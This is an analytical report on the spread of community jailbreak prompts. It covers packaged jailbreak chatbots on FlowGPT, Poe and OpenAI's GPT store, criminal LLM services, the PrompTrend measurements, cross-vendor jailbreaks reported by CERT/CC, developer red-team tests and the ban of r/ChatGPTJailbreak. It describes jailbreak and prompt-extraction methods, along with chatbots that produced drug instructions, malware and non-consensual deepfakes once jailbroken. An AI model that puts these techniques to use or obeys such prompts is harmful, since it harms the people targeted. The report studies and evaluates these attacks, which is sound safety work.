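A fake news story was an easy target, since misinformation had the highest success rate of any topic for every strategy in the tests of collected prompts. The participants also needed only one payload to work, and they were testing on GPT-3.5, the weaker of OpenAI's two main models. The experiment shows that many ordinary users could write a jailbreak for a single undemanding request, but not that they could have written a universal one that worked on dangerous questions. A good shared prompt would still have saved them effort.

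Yu and colleagues then tried replacing the human writer with a language model. They had it revise 766 failed attempts from the experiment up to 100 times each, and 729 of them eventually produced a fake news story. The system started with sentences from existing jailbreak prompts, so it also relied on text that other people had published.

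## Prompts packaged as ready-made chatbots

People who used the prompts in JailbreakHub had to find one, paste it into a chatbot and look for another when it stopped working. Packaging removes these steps. Someone builds a chatbot with the jailbreak prompt already inside it, and users open it and type their requests.

### What the user no longer has to do

Builders customise a chatbot by writing a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. The system prompt for a maths tutor might tell the model to explain every step. If the builder puts a universal jailbreak there instead, the user only has to supply the payload. The model then receives much the same text as if the user had pasted in both parts.

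The user of a ready-made chatbot may never see the jailbreak prompt or know it exists. If the model's developer blocks the prompt, the chatbot's builder can replace it and keep the same chatbot name.

Packaging also makes a jailbreak easier to remove. A host that deletes a packaged chatbot cuts off all its users at once, whereas readers can keep using prompts they saved from a deleted Reddit post. The host can also count how often people use the chatbot, which is more direct evidence of use than forum votes.

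Builders can hide a chatbot's prompt, but not very securely. *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of chatbots that help with cybercrime, found 55 that concealed their instructions. When the researchers asked each one to repeat what it had been told at the start, 54 revealed their prompts. The same request worked on 93% of the chatbots whose prompts were already visible, which let the researchers check that the recovered texts were roughly right.

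### FlowGPT

FlowGPT, a prompt-sharing site, supplied many of the later prompts in JailbreakHub. Its users publish each prompt with a model to run it on, so visitors can start chatting straight away. Li, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *FlowGPT* that people without AI expertise can use these chatbots directly, and they describe the site as more open than OpenAI's store for custom chatbots.

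FlowGPT raised $10 million in February 2024 (SiliconANGLE, *AI app startup FlowGPT raises $10M in funding*, 2024). It then claimed millions of monthly users in 110 countries (Chowdhry, *FlowGPT*, 2024). That figure includes users of all its chatbots, most of which may have had nothing to do with jailbreaks.

Lin and colleagues give a better idea of how much people used the jailbroken chatbots. They searched FlowGPT and Poe, a similar platform owned by Quora, for 73 keywords taken from criminal advertisements. They kept the chatbots whose descriptions or prompts looked unsafe and asked them for malicious code, phishing emails and phishing websites. A chatbot counted as malicious if at least one of three replies to a request contained code that compiled, a readable email or a working page. They found 73 such chatbots on FlowGPT and 125 on Poe.

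FlowGPT displays a usage count for each chatbot. The 73 malicious ones had about 774,000 uses in total, an average of about 10,600 each. The researchers also picked 100 popular ordinary chatbots from the site's main page, which averaged about 3,850 uses.

Lin and colleagues treat these figures as a sign of how far criminals misuse language models. The figures are good evidence that many people used packaged jailbreaks, but they don't show what people asked for, so they are weak evidence that many users were criminals. A chatbot that swore and wrote erotica for its regular users would still count as malicious if it wrote harmful code when the researchers asked. One person can also account for many uses, and a few very popular chatbots may have raised the average.

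Lin and colleagues reported the chatbots to FlowGPT in October 2023 and never got a reply. By March 2024, 63 of the 73 were still available, a drop of 14%. Poe asked for the names of the chatbots in November, and 87 of its 125 remained in March, a drop of 30%. Poe may have acted on the list, but creators also delete their own chatbots, and the researchers found no clear evidence that their reports led to the removals. They criticise FlowGPT for giving people access to models without safety restrictions and for failing to set or enforce clear rules.

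### GODMODE GPT

OpenAI offered a similar way to publish chatbots. Any paying ChatGPT user could build a customised version, called a GPT, and list it in the company's store. *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation* describes the store's moderation as light, summarising an investigation by the news site TechCrunch that found many GPTs apparently breaking the store's rules.

On 29 May 2024, someone using the name Pliny the Prompter released GODMODE GPT, a version of OpenAI's new GPT-4o model with a built-in jailbreak prompt. Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024) describes screenshots in which the chatbot gave instructions for making methamphetamine. The article says the prompt got around all of the model's restrictions, but Pliny claimed in the announcement only that it got around "most guardrails". Neither the screenshots nor the article shows whether the instructions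 were correct.

OpenAI removed GODMODE GPT within hours. By then it had gone "moderately viral" on X and Futurism had written about it. Tom's Hardware links the removal to this publicity, which is plausible, although OpenAI did not respond to Futurism's questions. The number of people who used the chatbot is unknown.

Pliny had already released a jailbreak for GPT-4o as plain text on 13 May, about four hours after the model's launch. According to VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), anyone could paste it into ChatGPT until OpenAI patched it. But Pliny told the site that, to his knowledge, none of his jailbreaks had ever been fully patched, and that a few retries or changed words were enough to make one work again.

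He had an obvious interest in saying so and gave no figures. But deleting a custom GPT does leave the underlying weakness in place. OpenAI would have had to change the model or its filters to stop the prompt from working elsewhere.

### Pliny's following and the argument over open publication

Pliny also founded BASI PROMPT1NG, a Discord server for jailbreakers. VentureBeat dates it to May 2023, but in the same 2024 article Pliny says he had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier. One of these dates is probably wrong, because he also says the server began with friends who had found him through his early posts. They set one another challenges, such as getting custom GPTs to reveal their hidden instructions.

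Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast episode with Pliny and a fellow jailbreaker called John V, puts the server's membership at 40,000. Web Directions' summary, also titled *Jailbreaking AGI*, dates the episode to 16 December 2025. An undated profile on the site Mythos, a weak source, gives Pliny more than 100,000 followers online. Many members of a server that size presumably never post, and the membership figure doesn't show how many use the prompts.

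Pliny told VentureBeat that publishing jailbreaks is "a public service" because it helps developers find and fix harmful weaknesses before they get out of hand. He considers most filters futile and thinks they block humour, songs and useful medical or financial analysis. He also believes the public should know what the models can really do. Web Directions reports that he later ran into a fault in the interface of Anthropic's jailbreaking challenge and called on the company to release the data it had collected.

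His arguments are hard to reconcile. If a few changed words can revive any of his jailbreaks, publishing them doesn't lead to a lasting fix and most benefits people who want to use them. Developers might still learn a general technique from a published prompt and train against it, but that is a stronger reason to publish the prompt or send it to them than to release GODMODE GPT. A packaged chatbot gives answers to people who can't write a jailbreak prompt, while other researchers have to extract the prompt before they can study it.

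Barton-Cooper and Gleave object to posting powerful jailbreaks before a fix exists, and their objection therefore applies especially to packaged ones. The main counterargument is that OpenAI could take down GODMODE GPT almost immediately, whereas it could not remove text posted on X.

Publicity can also get a developer's attention. Fortune's *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (2026) describes how a jailbreaker called Shilov posted about a discovery on X, went viral by the next morning and was then invited to test Anthropic's models privately. Vaibhav Kumar had heard from OpenAI only after his prompts became popular. These cases support giving a jailbreak some publicity, but a researcher can announce a discovery without publishing a working prompt.

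### What the criminal services sold

Lin and colleagues studied paid services by collecting 13,353 listings from nine underground markets and forums. They found 25 advertisements for 14 services, which they call Mallas, short for malicious applications of large language models. The first appeared in April 2023. The services promised malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites, mostly for a monthly fee of up to $199.

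The researchers obtained nine of the 14 services. They paid for seven and got two as free samples. They identified the underlying models from source code, hosting pages and network traffic. For three services, they also trained a classifier to identify which model had produced a reply, and it was right about 87% of the time in tests.

| Service | Underlying model | Why it didn't refuse | Code replies that compiled | Available in March 2024 |
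|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT | Not identified | Jailbreak prompt | 29% | Yes |
| MakerGPT | Not identified | Jailbreak prompt | 11% | Yes |
| XXXGPT | GPT-3.5 | Jailbreak prompt | 5% | Yes |
| EscapeGPT | GPT-3.5 (inferred) | Probably a jailbreak prompt | 67% | No |
| BadGPT | GPT-3.5 | Not established | 22% | No |
| DarkGPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 (inferred) | Few restrictions in the model | 65% | No |
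| Evil-GPT | OpenAI Davinci-003 | Few restrictions in the model | 57% | No |
| WolfGPT | OpenAI Davinci-002 | Few restrictions in the model | 52% | No |
| FreedomGPT | Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (inferred) | Few restrictions in the model | 21% | Yes |

Only three of the nine services definitely relied on a jailbreak prompt. EscapeGPT probably did too, because its network traffic contained references to GPT-3.5 and a jailbreak setting. That evidence is more convincing than the study's own overview, which lists EscapeGPT as running on an uncensored model. Four other services used models that Lin and colleagues considered uncensored, so their sellers needed no jailbreak.

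The free chatbots on FlowGPT and Poe depended much more on jailbreak prompts. GPT-3.5 powered 174 of the 198, and the researchers obtained prompts from all but one.

Buyers often got little for their money. The researchers ran 22 programs that were supposed to exploit two software flaws, and none worked. In a survey, people recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails, compared with 69% of phishing emails from other sources. Three sellers, including WormGPT's, advertised automatic access after payment but never gave it to the researchers.

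### How closely their prompts matched public ones

Lin and colleagues concluded the criminal prompts resembled public ones, but their evidence is mostly indirect. They compared the most characteristic words in their collection with those in 744 public jailbreak prompts, taken from the first version of the JailbreakHub study and from *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*. Few of the top ten words overlapped, and those that did were mainly obvious ones like "chatgpt" and "openai". "Dan" was among the top words in the prompts recovered from hidden instructions, which suggests some builders had borrowed at least the name.

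One closer match is EscapeGPT, whose recovered prompt cast the model as an evil confidant, much like a prompt on JailbreakChat. The character in the JailbreakChat prompt had escaped the matrix, and EscapeGPT's seller was named EscapeMatrix, so copying is a likely explanation here.

The researchers also compared the code that the services wrote with code that GPT-3.5 wrote in response to 96 public jailbreak prompts that still worked. They used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of elements that two sets share by the number found in either:

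$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

On a scale from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets, XXXGPT's code had an average similarity of 0.25 to the code from public prompts and 0.18 to the code from other services. Lin and colleagues see such differences as a warning that criminals could build a service from public prompts.

The warning is reasonable, but the comparison can't show that sellers copied those prompts. Evil-GPT's code was also closer to the public prompts' code (0.20 versus 0.17), even though it used no jailbreak prompt. Similar models tend to answer the same request in similar ways, whatever text comes before it. Comparing the prompts' wording, as Shen and colleagues did for JailbreakHub, would have tested for copying more directly.

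### Reach and removal

FlowGPT reached the most people, as far as the available evidence shows. Its jailbroken chatbots were free and easy to find. Its staff could have deleted them, but most stayed online for months after the researchers' report. OpenAI and Anthropic could also have intervened, since nearly all of these chatbots ran on their models, but cutting off FlowGPT altogether would have affected its ordinary users too.

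GODMODE GPT might have reached a large part of ChatGPT's audience if it had stayed online. OpenAI ran both the model and the platform, so it could remove the GPT without anyone else's agreement, and it did. But it had been slow to remove other GPTs that seemed to break its rules, and a packaged jailbreak with less publicity might have lasted longer.

The criminal services were probably much smaller. WormGPT's two known cryptocurrency addresses received 84 payments, worth $28,325, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. Other buyers may have paid in other ways, and a subscriber could use a service many times, so the number of payments isn't directly comparable with FlowGPT's usage counts. Some buyers reported that they never got access.

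Nobody could remove these services in one step, because the advertisement, the shop, the website and the model often belonged to different companies. In March 2024, all but one of the 25 advertisements were still up, but only four of the nine services the researchers had obtained were still available. BadGPT and EscapeGPT disappeared when their websites shut down. WolfGPT, Evil-GPT and DarkGPT stopped working when OpenAI retired the old Davinci models in January.

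All three services that definitely used jailbreak prompts stayed online. Three is too few to establish a pattern, and a service can stay online after its prompt stops working. Still, a seller can easily move a prompt to another model, whereas a service built on one unrestricted model needs continued access to it. FreedomGPT had that access because people can download its model and run it themselves, outside any developer's control.

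### Packaged jailbreaks in 2025 and 2026

In *When Generative AI Is Intimate, Sexy, and Violent*, published in April 2026, Li, Han and colleagues examined 376 chatbots with adult or violent content and 307 public conversations on FlowGPT. They sorted the chatbots into role-play characters (the most common type), story generators, image generators and "do-anything-now bots". The name of the last type suggests that builders were still using the DAN idea Walker had posted in 2022, although they may have written new prompts for it.

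The study also found that some chatbots produced explicit material when the user hadn't asked for it. A user who pastes in a jailbreak prompt chooses to break the rules, but a packaged chatbot's builder has already made that choice, and visitors may not know it.

Criminals may also have less need to build their own chatbots if they can misuse somebody else's. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025) tried jailbreak prompts on 14,904 custom GPTs from OpenAI's store. It distinguishes GPTs built for malicious purposes from ordinary ones whose weak defences users can get around. Its tests measure how well the GPTs resist attacks, so they can't show whether builders of malicious GPTs take their prompts from public collections.

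The best evidence on this point for the criminal services still dates from 2023. Lin and colleagues finished their paper in June 2024, when new services were appearing on underground forums, and left those for later research. A developer could check newer packaged chatbots in the same way, since 143 of the 198 in their study displayed their prompts.

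## Community prompts tested on the models of 2025 and 2026

Most tests of shared jailbreak prompts ran on models that developers have since replaced. *PrompTrend*, a preprint from July 2025, collected 198 prompts from online communities between January and May 2025 and tested them on nine newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Only 2.0% of the attempts succeeded. A program rewrote every prompt before the models received it, so this rate doesn't measure how well the prompts worked as originally shared.

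### How the researchers collected the prompts

Software checked GitHub, X, security forums, public Discord servers and three subreddits every hour. It scored each post against a list of 127 terms connected with attacks on language models. A language model then rated the high-scoring posts for relevance to security and potential harm.

This produced 352 candidates, of which 312 were readable. The researchers then removed near-duplicates, which left 198 prompts. A program turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and two texts counted as duplicates if their similarity was above 0.85, where 1 is the maximum. In principle, this method can match two versions of the grandma exploit that share few words, which the character-by-character comparison in JailbreakHub could not do.

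Other figures in the paper are hard to reconcile with these. The paper describes filters that cut 2.1 million posts a day to 43,000 candidates and then to 2,800 unique vulnerabilities, far more than 352. None of the 198 prompts came from X, although it was one of the monitored platforms. Discord supplied 85 (42.9%).

### Seventy-one versions of every prompt

The rewriting program produced 71 versions of each prompt. Some added an emotional appeal, while others translated the text or put it into code. The researchers tested every version on every model, which should have taken 198 × 71 × 9 = 126,522 tests. The paper reports 199,368 and attributes the difference to repeated attempts after technical failures. But 199,368 is exactly 312 × 71 × 9, so the researchers probably tested all 312 readable files, including the duplicates. If so, a prompt that several people had posted counted several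 times.

Keyword rules sorted the clear replies, and people reviewed the ambiguous ones. The models refused in 52.9% of the tests and produced harmful content, which counted as success, in 2.0%. Another 44.9% of the replies were ambiguous or complied only in part. Because this group is so large, the success rate depends heavily on how the researchers classified it. If they had counted just one in twenty of these replies as a success, the overall rate would have more than doubled, to 4.2%.

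The averaging also hides prompts that work well in only one form. If one version of a prompt succeeded on all nine models and the other 70 versions always failed, the prompt would have a below-average success rate of 1.4%, but anyone with the working version would have a reliable jailbreak. A rewrite could also add a trick that the original lacked. Versions with an emotional appeal succeeded most often, in 4.9% of tests.

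The 2.0% in *PrompTrend* can't be compared with the average of 68.5% that Shen and colleagues measured on GPT-3.5 in 2023. They used prompts as people had posted them, asked the same questions with each, and counted any real answer as a success, even to a request for financial advice. *PrompTrend* had no common list of questions and counted only harmful content. The prompts and models also differed. Measuring the change since 2023 would require running the old prompts and questions on the new models and scoring the replies in the same way.

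### Discord's small lead

Prompts from Discord had the highest average success rate, but the results for the two developers' models differ:

| Source | Prompts | All nine models | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| GitHub | 36 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

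Discord's lead comes entirely from Anthropic's models. On OpenAI's models, the three largest sources rank in the reverse order, and only 0.2 percentage points separate them. The researchers call the differences between the two developers' models small, but they still advise organisations that use Claude to concentrate on Discord and say that users of OpenAI's models face more risk from GitHub.

The paper gives a narrow margin of error for these rates, for example 3.7% to 4.1% for Discord prompts on Anthropic's models. Calculating a margin this narrow means counting each of about 30,000 tests as separate evidence, but all of them reuse the same 85 prompts. If one version of a prompt works, similar versions probably will too. Replacing a single Discord prompt that always failed with one that worked in 60% of its tests would raise Discord's average by 0.7 points, which equals its lead over Reddit.

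The researchers also conclude that people invent and refine jailbreaks on Discord before taking them to slower platforms. Their study couldn't test this, because it recorded where the software found each prompt but didn't track prompts between platforms. The paper's diagram of a jailbreak moving between platforms is hypothetical. The idea is plausible, and dated posts in JailbreakHub showed a similar pattern in early 2023, though the starting points included Reddit as well as Discord.

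The conclusion that newer models aren't necessarily safer has better support. Attacks succeeded most often against Claude 4 Sonnet, at 4.1%, compared with 1.3% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and least often against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.6%. But Claude 4 Sonnet gave ambiguous replies in 59.0% of tests and GPT-4.5 in 29.0%, so counting these replies differently could considerably change the gap between the two models. The researchers also reached OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure service, where extra filters may have blocked some attempts.

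### A risk score that includes popularity

*PrompTrend* also proposes a score from 0 to 100 for how dangerous a shared jailbreak is. The full version has six parts. Potential harm and technical sophistication each count for 20%. Community adoption, success on different models, persistence after patches and speed of spread each count for 15%. The score rises further if people produce variants or build the jailbreak into a tool, and falls if a developer takes effective action against it.

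For a developer deciding what to fix first, persistence and speed of spread would be especially useful. The researchers planned to measure persistence by testing each prompt again after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but had not yet done so. The score they used had only three parts:

$$\text{score} = 0.33H + 0.33S + 0.33A,$$

where $H$ is potential harm, $S$ is sophistication and $A$ is adoption, each from 0 to 100. They estimated adoption from engagement figures, so it measures how much attention a post got and not how many people used the prompt.

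The paper gives sophisticated prompts higher scores, which is odd if the aim is to predict use, because a crude prompt that anyone can copy is easier to use than a complicated one. A prompt that scores 90 for harm, 90 for adoption and 10 for sophistication gets a total of 62.7, which the paper would class as a moderate risk. Anthropic's draft severity scale instead adds points when an attack takes little effort.

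No prompt in the study scored above 47, and the high-risk category starts at 67. The researchers took this as a sign that severe threats are rare in public forums. That may be true, but a prompt could also miss the high-risk category because it was simple or had little engagement.

In the tests, prompts with low scores succeeded 11.3% of the time and those with moderate scores 16.9%. Both figures are far above the overall rate of 2.0%, apparently because the unit of analysis had changed. This analysis covered 22,152 cases (312 × 71), so a version probably counted as successful if it worked on at least one of the nine models.

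The check was also less independent than it looks, because the researchers changed the category boundaries after finding that prompts scoring 42 to 47 succeeded less often than those scoring 34 to 41. The new boundaries put both ranges in the moderate category, which hides the drop. The correlation between score and success was 0.318, so the score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in success. Even a much stronger correlation would show only that the score predicts success in a test. The researchers had no chat logs, so they couldn't check whether people used the popular prompts more.

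### Two jailbreaks that worked across companies

The paper states several times that few attacks carry over from one developer's models to another's, citing a figure of 16.9%. In the results, this is the share of rewriting methods (12 of 71) that succeeded more than 2% of the time on models from more than one family. The discussion presents the same figure as a share of successful prompts, but no whole number of the 198 prompts comes to 16.9%. The 2% threshold also made transfer hard to demonstrate, because the average success rate on OpenAI's models was only 1.3%.

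On 25 April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a body at Carnegie Mellon University that notifies companies of security flaws, reported two jailbreaks that each worked on several companies' products with almost exactly the same wording. According to its note, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*, the first affected ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral's chatbot, and the second affected all of these except Meta AI.

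The note lists DeepSeek as affected by the first jailbreak in one place and unaffected in another. It also reports that various companies had made statements and altered their services, but it reproduces only DeepSeek's statement, which described the problem as a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture. The note doesn't establish which companies had patched the jailbreaks, or when.

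CERT/CC's note gives no success rates or numbers of attempts, so it is compatible with the finding that most attacks transfer poorly. It does show that some prompts transfer, and these may matter despite being rare, because people can use the same text on whichever chatbot they have and several developers have to patch it. A developer that watched only for prompts aimed at its own models could miss one written for a competitor's.

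A jailbreak with wide reach isn't necessarily severe. CERT/CC considered both jailbreaks to be "of low severity on their own", though it warned that a motivated attacker could use them to get help with weapons, drugs or malware. Such ratings are hard to compare because, as Anthropic pointed out in 2026, the industry has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

CERT/CC notified five of the companies on 6 March, 50 days before publication. Meta got 38 days' notice, and X, which CERT/CC lists as Grok's developer, got 17. The companies therefore had some time to act before the note appeared, which they don't have when someone posts a jailbreak on Reddit without warning them.

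### Known jailbreaks in developers' own tests

Developers also test new models on old attacks, but these are often not the prompts that people shared on Reddit or Discord. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model, reports a test using "known jailbreaks". Other AI models, including one called GPT-Red, wrote these prompts to break earlier GPT models. The prompts cover biological weapons and other biological risks, violence and cybersecurity.

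OpenAI reports that Astra refused at high rates, while GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often. It notes that the lower rates are expected, because the attackers had designed the prompts to work on earlier models. A new model with just as many weaknesses, but different ones, would also look better in this comparison. To check that Astra hadn't just learned particular attacks, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used to produce training data. The test covered only the model, whereas ChatGPT also has classifiers and other safeguards, so a prompt that succeeded in the test might still fail there.

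OpenAI also runs regression tests, described in its *Safety overview* (2026), to check that jailbreaks found in previous testing periods don't work on Astra. These tests guard against old weaknesses returning when the company trains a new model. For an earlier comparison between models, OpenAI used StrongReject, an academic collection of jailbreak tests.

Several of OpenAI's recent reports also include Production Benchmarks, which represent difficult conversations from actual use. These have an advantage over collected forum posts because they reflect the kinds of messages people have sent to a chatbot. But OpenAI built the benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The benchmarks can't show how common shared jailbreak prompts are among ChatGPT's users, although the company's own records could.

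Anthropic relies more on attackers that adapt. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an automated attacker that can make up to 400 calls to the model. The attacker gets feedback on which attempts the safeguards blocked, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted it about as well as Fable 5 had. Testers from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak.

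The test closest to community practice used an attacker built by the security company Gray Swan and trained partly on real attack techniques from its Arena. The attacker asked Fable 5.1 200 questions, half of them harmful and half dual-use. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones. This is a good result for the safeguards, but the attacker used learned techniques rather than a fixed set of public prompts, so the test doesn't measure how often old prompts succeed.

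Results can also depend on how people reach the model. When Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests directly, without added instructions, 94.67% of the replies were harmless. On the company's website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. These were not jailbreak tests, but they suggest that results from direct access, like those in *PrompTrend*, may not apply to people who use a chatbot's website.

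### Old prompts on new models

The most direct evidence about old jailbreaks comes from 0DIN, a company that pays researchers to report them. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the company ran its whole catalogue of known jailbreaks on three Claude models. 130 worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, though the Fable 5 run ended early because Anthropic suspended access to the model.

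The direction is encouraging and the opposite of what *PrompTrend* found for earlier Claude models. But Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or the criterion for a successful jailbreak, so the counts can't be turned into success rates. If 0DIN added jailbreaks between the runs, the counts don't refer to the same set. The article also promotes the company's scanning product. Some jailbreaks in the catalogue may have been private reports that ordinary users had never seen.

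People can disagree about whether a jailbreak worked. Kovacs reports in SecurityWeek that soon after Fable 5's launch, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic examined the claim and concluded that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but a count of working jailbreaks that nobody else has checked could include similar cases.

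A stricter test supports the view that fixed tricks have become much weaker. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (Franco, 2026) used automated attacks and counted one as successful only if most of a panel of three AI judges confirmed it. Fixed ways of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the successful attacks adapted to the model's answers.

A person who rewords a jailbreak prompt after each refusal is closer to the second kind of attacker. Repetition alone can make a large difference. If each attempt has a probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that a model resists all $n$ of them is

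$$(1-p)^n.$$

If attempts were independent, a model that resists 99% of single attempts would have about a 13% chance of resisting 200 in a row. Real attempts aren't independent, since someone who pastes the same failing text 200 times learns little, while someone who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than this calculation predicts. OpenAI therefore reports how well Astra resists jailbreaks as the number of attempts grows, and finds that it does better than earlier models. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic reported success rates over campaigns of 200 attempts for Claude Opus 4.5, and warns that developers' results vary widely and can mislead customers.

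A low success rate for old prompts is therefore weak evidence about whether someone can write a new one that works. Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks*, which covers two years of testing with most of the leading developers, reports that every leading model tested could still be jailbroken, though doing so had become much harder. Someone who copied a popular prompt from Reddit in 2023 didn't need the skill to write one, and could jailbreak a model the same way again whenever a skilled jailbreaker posted a prompt that worked on the current model.

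## The growth, ban and dispersal of r/ChatGPTJailbreak

r/ChatGPTJailbreak was a subreddit for getting chatbots past their safety rules. It had about 13,000 members when Shen and colleagues described it for their 2023 study. When Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025, it had more than 229,000, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb. The membership had grown about seventeenfold, and these figures leave out readers who copied a prompt without joining.

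### What members shared

Despite its name, the forum also covered other companies' chatbots. RoboRhythms' *r/ChatGPTJailbreak Banned After Rule 8 Enforcement*, an unsigned blog post opposing the ban, calls the forum an "informal stress test". By this account, members compared notes on how the rules changed, how safeguards weakened during long conversations and what wording got past filters. Users of such forums mostly tested a prompt by trying it and commenting on whether it worked.

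Reddit's ban made all of the forum's earlier posts inaccessible, which removed most of the record of how people tested prompts and which ones the moderators allowed or took down.

The best-documented posts concern fake pictures of women in bikinis. In December 2025 WIRED reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make them from photos of clothed women, often without the women's consent. Mwende (2025) summarises the investigation for the Kenyan newspaper The Star in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*. One Reddit thread had become a hub for sharing ways to make Google's Gemini produce such pictures. A user posted a photo of a woman in a sari and asked others to replace her clothes with a bikini, and another replied with the altered image.

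Mwende doesn't name the subreddit, but Shopifreaks' *Google and OpenAI chatbots strip women in photos to bikinis* (2025), a short newsletter item, links the report to "communities like r/ChatGPTJailbreak".

The sari exchange is unusually direct evidence of use, because the request and the result appeared in the same thread. It also shows that someone could get a forbidden image without learning a prompt, by asking a stranger to make it. But it is a single case, and the stranger may not have needed a clever jailbreak, since basic instructions in plain English produced such images in WIRED's limited tests.

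Google told WIRED that its policies prohibit sexually explicit content and that it keeps updating its tools. OpenAI said it had relaxed some restrictions on adult bodies in nonsexual situations earlier that year, but still prohibited altering a person's likeness without consent and took action against violators, including banning accounts. If plain requests work, blocking the prompts in circulation will not solve the problem.

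### The reason Reddit gave

After the ban, visitors saw a notice that the forum had violated Rule 8 of Reddit's content policy, which prohibits breaking the site or interfering with its normal use. The notice didn't specify how members had broken the rule.

A Reddit spokesperson also told WIRED that the site's rules prohibit intimate images shared without consent, "including the behavior in question", and that Reddit had banned the subreddit where the discussion took place. Rule 8 doesn't mention intimate images, and in Mwende's report the spokesperson doesn't say that the images were the reason for the ban.

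The order of events doesn't show whether WIRED's alert prompted the ban either. Reddit's safety team removed the sari request and the altered image after WIRED alerted it. The alert probably came before the ban, because Reddit would have had little reason to remove them separately if it had already banned the whole forum. But Reddit could have decided on the ban for another reason, or before it heard from WIRED.

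Other explanations have even less support. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that jailbreak prompts might interfere with Reddit's agreements to share data with companies such as OpenAI. RoboRhythms infers from the abrupt ban and vague explanation that Reddit wanted to discourage open discussion of weak safeguards. The same post says that most of Reddit's actions against subreddits in 2024 enforced its content policy, which is equally consistent with an ordinary ban.

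A user on X complained that r/ChatGPTJailbreak had received no warning. Reddit often quarantines a community before banning it. A quarantine removes the community from search results, shows visitors a warning page, and gives moderators a chance to change how they run it. If r/ChatGPTJailbreak received no warning, its members had little time to save their posts or agree on where to go next.

### The argument for open discussion

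Defenders of the forum argued that it helped developers by exposing weaknesses. RoboRhythms predicts that people will keep jailbreaking in private, where developers see less of it and nobody challenges reckless ideas. It also warns that scattered groups will lose track of what others have already discovered.

The point about lost knowledge is a good one, since a ban removes old discussions as well as preventing new ones. The claim that developers benefit holds only if they read the forum and act on it. Alex Albert's account of OpenAI using his website suggests that at least one company did something similar in 2023. But publishing a request to undress a particular woman is hard to justify as safety research, because Google would learn just as much from a private report.

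Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an arrangement that would keep much of the benefit to developers. They want companies to accept jailbreak reports from the public and publish the criteria they use to judge severity. Later, an independent clearinghouse would evaluate reports, pass them to every affected developer and arrange when the researcher could publish. This would preserve a record of discoveries without giving a working prompt to a forum's whole readership. It wouldn't replace the conversation among hobbyists, some of whom posted jailbreaks because they wanted to use them.

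### Where members went

Within hours of the ban, PiunikaWeb reported that displaced Reddit users were filling Discord servers and that some were moving their prompts to decentralised platforms. It named no servers and gave no figures. The move to Discord is plausible because jailbreakers already had large communities there, including Pliny's, but Reddit members who posted on Discord that day may have joined years earlier.

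The evidence for a new self-hosted forum is firmer. URLert, a service that assesses websites for security risks, lists a site for jailbreak prompts whose domain was registered on 20 December, two days after the ban. The site runs on Lemmy, free software for building Reddit-like forums, and is presented as part of the same community. It covers ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

The date and the claimed connection suggest that someone set up the site as a replacement, but they don't show that many members followed. URLert labels its traffic low and places it around 1.8 millionth in Tranco, a ranking of websites by popularity. A prompt posted there would presumably reach far fewer casual readers than one posted on Reddit.

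Members may also have moved to other subreddits, but there is no comparable evidence that they did. Reddit can ban a forum without banning its users. In June 2020, it shut down thousands of hateful forums at once but left their users' accounts open (Di Lizia and Shevchenko, 2026, *Can hate speech be banned online?*). If Reddit did the same here, former members could still post jailbreaks in any subreddit whose moderators tolerated them.

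### X's new terms

Two days before the Reddit ban, X announced new terms of service that would take effect on 15 January 2026. The company's summary, *Updates to our Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), says that users are responsible for their prompts and the results. It also mentions "additional prohibitions against interfering with the services" but doesn't use the word "jailbreaking".

CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* quotes a clause in X's terms that counts attempts to get around the platform's controls as misuse, including by "jailbreaking" or prompt injection (slipping hostile instructions into the text a model reads). The equivalent list in X's 2024 terms had no such wording. PiunikaWeb credits Pliny with spotting the change and says X could close the accounts of people who broke the rule.

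As CryptoSlate describes it, the clause protects X's own AI features, such as the chatbot Grok. It doesn't clearly forbid posting a ChatGPT jailbreak prompt on X. Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures told IT Brew that posts on X often link to the Discord servers where people develop jailbreak techniques. X could enforce the clause strictly against people who jailbreak Grok and still leave those links up.

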